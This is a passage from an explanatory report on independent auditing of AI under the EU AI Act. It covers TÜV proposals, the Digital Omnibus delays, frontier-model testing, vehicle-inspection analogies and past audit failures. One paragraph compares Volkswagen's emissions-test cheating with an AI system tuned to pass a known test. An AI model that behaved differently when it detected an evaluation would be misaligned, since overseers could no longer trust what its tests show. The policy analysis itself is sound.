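TÜV Austria called the fear of over-regulation "a bogus argument" and said the cost of its own audits, even of complex models, had been economically justifiable. But it published no prices, and its customers had volunteered, so they presumably thought the audits worth paying for. The TÜV-Verband took the cost more seriously and suggested public funding for small companies and start-ups.

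The TÜV-Verband's reply on delay is its weakest. It said independent tests drive innovation by giving companies legal certainty and consumers confidence. Those benefits may help a product once it is on sale, but they don't shorten the wait for testing. Companies also face that wait again after every substantial modification, because the system must then be retested, a requirement the association itself defended.

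### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply six days later, on 2 August 2026.

Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* (2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028. The first date covers hiring software. National Law Review (2026) also lists education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses whose rules were delayed.

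A system on sale before the date the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without even an internal conformity assessment. Providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

Lawmakers also disagreed about whether to move AI in products out of the AI Act and into the laws for each type of product. The Act already treats cars, aircraft and railways this way. Hardly any of its articles apply to them directly, and its requirements take effect only when the EU writes them into the rules for that sector. The requirements do apply directly to medical devices, lifts and toys.

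The final text keeps most of these products under the Act, but machinery seems to be the exception. The Omnibus's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation. The new list of codes for notified bodies also skips the first product law in the Act's list, which was the one on machinery, and starts with the second.

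For the remaining products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit individual duties under the AI Act. It may do so only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. In principle this suits the TÜV-Verband, which warned in 2023 against overlapping requirements for medical devices. But in September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called on the EU not to weaken the Act any further.

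Germany's implementing act, the KI-MIG, doesn't change Article 43 of the EU AI Act, so the hiring software needs no notified body in Germany either. In its May 2026 entry in the register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act*, 2026), the TÜV-Verband says it wants a workable interpretation of the EU AI Act with the highest possible level of protection, especially in areas such as medicine and transport.

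It is unclear whether any organisation has yet become a notified body under the AI Act. In an undated press release, TÜV SÜD says the designation procedures are still under way. It also says that a notified body must verify the conformity of AI in the higher risk classes, which is wrong for most Annex III systems.

Notified bodies for products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. Each designation covers particular products and technologies. There are separate codes, for example, for systems that process images, systems that process text, and new technologies such as AI agents.

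A shortage of notified bodies would affect biometrics most directly. If there are no standards by December 2027, the provider of a new biometric system for private customers will need a notified body and could not complete the assessment without one. The delay gives testing organisations time to prepare, but nobody will know for a while whether the assessment system works.

### Testing frontier models before release

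In September 2026 the TÜVs turned to frontier models. They wanted models such as ChatGPT's to pass independent safety tests before reaching the market, and thought it was not enough to involve testers only during development, according to *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), a news report of 17 September. The TÜV-Verband issued its formal demand on 21 September, and Dirk Stenkamp justified it by citing recent safety incidents involving new models.

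The association proposed testing by authorities or under a public mandate. This would differ from the notified-body model, in which the provider chooses the examiner. A public mandate could remove that choice, depending on how the law is written.

The TÜV-Verband and the TÜV AI.Lab then published a joint white paper, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, which calls for independent tests, testing expertise of Europe's own and binding international safety rules. The trade magazine *manage it* summarises the plan in its article *Frontier-KI*. Evaluators would examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and real conditions of use together, during development, before release and once it is in use. Where a model runs in factories, transport or energy supply, testing organisations that know the industry would take part.

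That last element would give the TÜVs a natural role, since they already inspect such installations. It also makes technical sense, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can cause damage when it controls a machine. But expertise in industrial plants is not enough to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

The AI Act already has rules for the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

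Under Article 55 the provider then has to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The provider can use an approved code of practice to show that it complies. It does all this itself, and no notified body is involved because Article 43 does not apply to the model as such. The documentation must describe any external adversarial testing that was done.

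The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law thus allows an outside examination but does not require one before release. The TÜV proposal would make such an examination a condition for entering the market.

Germany's National Security Council has also decided to set up the AI Security Institute, according to the TÜV-Verband, which in September asked for enough resources for both the institute and the EU's AI Office. More staff would let public bodies test more models, but requiring developers to submit models before release would still need new legislation.

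## Does the comparison with vehicle inspection hold?

The comparison holds only in part. A test of an AI system before sale resembles the approval of a new car model more than the regular inspection of cars already on the road. Researchers also disagree about whether the regular inspection prevents accidents, and a large randomised trial found no effect.

The TÜVs' argument begins with machines that people once feared, such as lifts. Passengers cannot judge a lift's cables, and its manufacturer wants to sell it, so an independent engineer examines it and people ride it without worrying. Similarly, a job applicant cannot inspect the software that ranks applications, and its seller profits from judging it good enough. An outside expert would know more than the applicant and have less reason than the seller to be lenient.

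In 2022 the TÜV-Verband applied this reasoning to discrimination. It told the Bundestag that the law needed clear rules for data and algorithms, and that an independent body had to check both for compliance. At the launch of the joint certificates in November 2026, it argued that anyone who relies on AI in a factory or in advice on care must know what the AI can do in that setting. In its demands on EU policy, it also recommends independent testers as an alternative to intervention by authorities.

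Much of this would hold even if AI had nothing in common with lifts or cars, because people who cannot check a product themselves benefit from an honest expert's assessment. The comparison also implies that experts can recognise a dangerous AI system as they recognise worn brakes, and that compulsory tests make people safer.

### Two ways to test a car

In Germany a new private car is first inspected after three years and then every two years, while taxis are inspected every year. The inspector works through a fixed list that includes brakes, steering, lights, tyres and emissions, and grades defects by severity. A car with only minor defects gets its inspection sticker, although the owner must repair them. If a defect is more serious, the owner must repair the car and bring it back within a month. If the car is unsafe for traffic, the inspector removes the old sticker and informs the registration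 authority, and the owner is not allowed to drive the car.

*Type approval* applies to a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer submits examples of the new model to a testing organisation, often a TÜV, which tests braking, emissions and much else. A public authority, in Germany the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, then decides whether to approve the type. Once it is approved, the manufacturer may build thousands of cars to that design and confirms that each one matches it.

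TÜV Austria's test of one version of an AI system and a notified body's assessment under the AI Act both resemble type approval of a car model. The slogan "TÜV für KI" instead suggests periodic vehicle inspection, and in September 2026 Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie gut KI ist* asked whether there would ever be a TÜV sticker for AI. A public authority approves a car model based on the tests, whereas a private notified body normally issues the certificate for an AI system itself.

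Type approval has also failed badly. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that fully activated the emissions controls only when it detected a laboratory test. The cars passed because testers measured them under predictable conditions. A provider could tune an AI system to a known test in the same way.

### Where AI differs from a car

Vehicle inspectors check cars against agreed limits, such as the legal minimum tread depth for tyres, so two inspectors should reach the same verdict. Most AI products have no such limits yet. This difference may shrink, because standards committees could set limits for narrow tasks such as finding tumours on scans, just as somebody had to set the limit for tread depth.

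Cars fail in well-known ways. Brake pads wear down, frames rust and bulbs burn out, so inspectors can find most defects with a fixed checklist. But a system that has learned from data can fail on a kind of input that nobody thought to include. A checklist can still help with mistakes that recur in AI development, such as letting test data leak into training.

Every car is inspected separately because cars wear, and two from the same production line may be in very different condition three years later. Copies of a program stay identical as long as nobody changes them, so one test covers them all. That makes AI cheaper to test per copy, but any fault the tester misses is present in every copy. Cars are becoming more dependent on software, and Autohaus' *TÜV Nord Mobilität* describes how this is changing the work of the company's vehicle inspectors.

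The comparison is weakest for general-purpose models. A car does one kind of job, on roads, but the same language model may write letters, answer medical questions and produce computer code, so a tester cannot draw a sample that represents all its uses. Testers can look for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. Finding none is useful, but it is a narrower result than finding that a car is roadworthy. Yet the TÜV-Verband demanded compulsory tests for these models in September 2026.

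### Testing again after an update

Inspection at fixed intervals suits a machine that wears out gradually. But software changes when its provider updates it, so the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. German vehicle law has a similar rule. A car can lose its operating permit if its owner makes a change likely to endanger others, such as fitting unsuitable wheels, and an expert must then examine the car.

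Re-testing works well when the change is a clear event. If the maker of a tumour detection program replaces its model, a notified body can examine the new version before hospitals use it. But each statistical test needs new cases. If each test takes 299 cases, as in the earlier example, a provider that made a substantial change every month would need 3,588 a year, each with a reliably established answer.

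The rule does not help when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the program begins to miss tumours because the images look different. The program itself has not changed, so no new assessment is required. Inspections at fixed intervals, like those for cars, could catch the problem and may be a real improvement. Where a notified body is involved, its periodic audits and the expiry of the certificate partly serve this purpose. Hiring software, which does not need a notified body, depends on the provider's own monitoring and on the authorities.

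Many small updates can also add up to a large change even though none is substantial by itself. The provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it saves time and money by deciding that it is not. If a product is built on another company's language model, that company may update the model without the product's provider noticing.

### Does inspecting cars prevent accidents?

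The best evidence comes from a Norwegian experiment in the late 1980s. Researchers randomly divided about 204,000 cars into three groups. They had 46,000 inspected every year for three years, had another 46,000 inspected once, and left 112,000 uninspected. Over four years, the groups had the same accident rates, although the inspected cars were in better technical condition.

wheelchair.ch's *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules* identifies the trial's author as Stein Fosser and notes that the groups were large enough to reveal differences above 3%. The trial therefore leaves room for a smaller benefit. Norway also carried out roadside inspections at the time, so the result shows what regular inspections added to those, and not what would happen without any checks.

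After 1995, Norway introduced large-scale regular vehicle inspections. Christensen and Elvik combined a major insurer's accident records with the public roads administration's inspection data and analysed accident counts with a regression model. Cars with defects had more accidents before their inspection, and inspections greatly reduced the number of defects, but the researchers found no effect of inspections on the accident rate.

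They suggested that people may drive more carefully in a car they know is faulty, and less carefully once it is repaired. Owners who neglect their cars may also be more dangerous drivers in general, in which case the defects did not cause all the extra accidents. This second study did not assign inspections at random, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment, but its results are in the same direction.

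Other findings are more favourable. An analysis of accident rates by the time since a car's last inspection found an immediate safety benefit that then declined. *Effects on accidents of technical inspections of heavy goods vehicles in Norway* (2022) found fewer accidents when the number of inspections rose and more when it fell. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* presents a comparison of American states as evidence that inspection saves lives. CITA, an international association of vehicle inspection organisations, supported the research. None of these studies used random assignment, so other differences between vehicles, years or states could explain part of the results.

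The evidence shows that inspection improves cars, but for private cars, any effect on accidents seems to be small or short-lived. AI audits may still be useful. A driver's mistake can cause a crash in a perfectly maintained car, which limits what repairs can achieve. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the error itself is the harm, so an audit that reduced errors should help more directly. However, users may adapt as drivers do. For example, a recruiter who trusts a certificate might stop looking at the rejected applications. These studies also don't measure type approval, the procedure that AI tests resemble more closely.

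### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone gel that was cheaper and more dangerous than the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed that approval three times, and certified the design of the implants in 2004. The fraud began in October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The French health products agency discovered the wrong gel when it inspected the company in March 2010.

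In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body, such as the auditor, had no general duty to test the implants, visit without warning or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there were signs that a product might not comply, it had to take all the measures necessary to do its job.

PIP's purchasing records contained such a sign. The company bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV Rheinland's auditors reviewed the purchasing department in November 2004 and did not act on the mismatch. The TÜV companies argued that comparing orders with production was complicated and that they had no reason to do it. They added that reported ruptures had been about average for years. The Cour de cassation considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

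TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of the fraud, and says its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. Both points are fair but incomplete. PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, and the law allowed them to rely largely on documents, but those documents contained a warning of the fraud.

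Courts disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling in 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). In 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected 6,205 other claims because the documents did not show that the women had the certified model. Later that year a Paris appeal court limited liability in another group of cases to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

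In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but partly overturned the Aix judgment, because the Aix judges had counted the consequences from April 2001, before the fraud began. The case went to an appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions the parties could challenge again. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings that also found the certifier can be liable. The principle is now well established in France, but women who received the implants spent more than a decade in litigation over what the auditor owed them.

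An AI provider could similarly declare one set of training data and use another. The AI Act gives notified bodies better tools against this than the old medical device rules did, including access to data and the power to run their own tests. The EU's newer medical device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years, while the AI Act provides for periodic audits but does not require any to be unannounced.

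### The dam that TÜV SÜD declared stable

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable the previous September, under a contract with the dam's owner, the mining company Vale. Here the engineers had to assess the structure itself, including the risk of *liquefaction*, in which wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows.

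The engineers recognised this risk. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09, so the material's estimated strength exceeded the load by only 9%. Specialists advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3. The subsidiary nevertheless signed the declaration. In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged five people from TÜV SÜD and eleven from Vale with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. They accused Vale of pressuring its auditors, who also hoped for further contracts. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that the declaration complied with the rules. Relatives of victims also sued the company in Munich, where a court began hearing the case in September 2021.

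A closer look at PIP's records would have exposed the danger. The engineers at Brumadinho already had a worrying number, so more testing would have helped only if they had also been free to refuse their client a declaration.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The TÜVs would sell the audits they want the law to require. Evidence that the audits work should therefore come from somebody else, although this conflict of interest does not make the case for audits wrong.

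A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the arrangement can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, 473 plants took part. The 240 in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had some measurements repeated, and in the second year rewarded auditors for accuracy.

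Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants under the new system then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The Gujarat regulator began changing its rules in response.

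The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of random assignment on the improvement from the effects of the repeat measurements and the bonuses. German TÜVs are also larger than the auditors in Gujarat and work under closer supervision. But providers of AI systems normally choose and pay their notified body, just as the plants in the control group chose and paid their auditors. A public authority could assign the notified body and collect the fee. The TÜVs would still get the work, and a provider could no longer reward a lenient examiner with the next contract.

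The TÜVs can point to accreditation, liability and reputation in their defence. However, the TÜV-Verband complains in *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* that access to accreditation is not equally fast or reliable across the EU. Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but the PIP claims show how slowly it can work. Reputation matters to a company whose business depends on trust, though customers rarely hear about a poor audit unless something goes badly wrong. TÜV Rheinland's size today suggests that even the PIP scandal did not drive most of its customers away.

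### What the public wants

The polling company forsa surveyed 1,009 people aged 16 and over for the TÜV-Verband in 2026. Asked whom they trusted most to check the safety of AI reliably, 55% named independent testing organisations and 6% named the manufacturers, according to Neiss's *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026* (2026). Of those surveyed, 94% supported compulsory independent tests of risky systems before use, and 91% wanted new tests after major changes or updates. Hesse reported that 73% considered voluntary certificates and seals important.

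At this sample size, the margin of error for the 55% is about three percentage points, so the gap between testers and manufacturers is too large to be explained by sampling error. The survey is good evidence that people in Germany want outside checks and do not want manufacturers to judge themselves. It is not evidence that the checks find dangerous faults, because most respondents have no way of knowing whether they do. Someone may also favour testing in general but object to a higher price or a later release. The answer "independent testing organisations" covers both an auditor whom the provider chooses and pays and one whom a public authority assigns.
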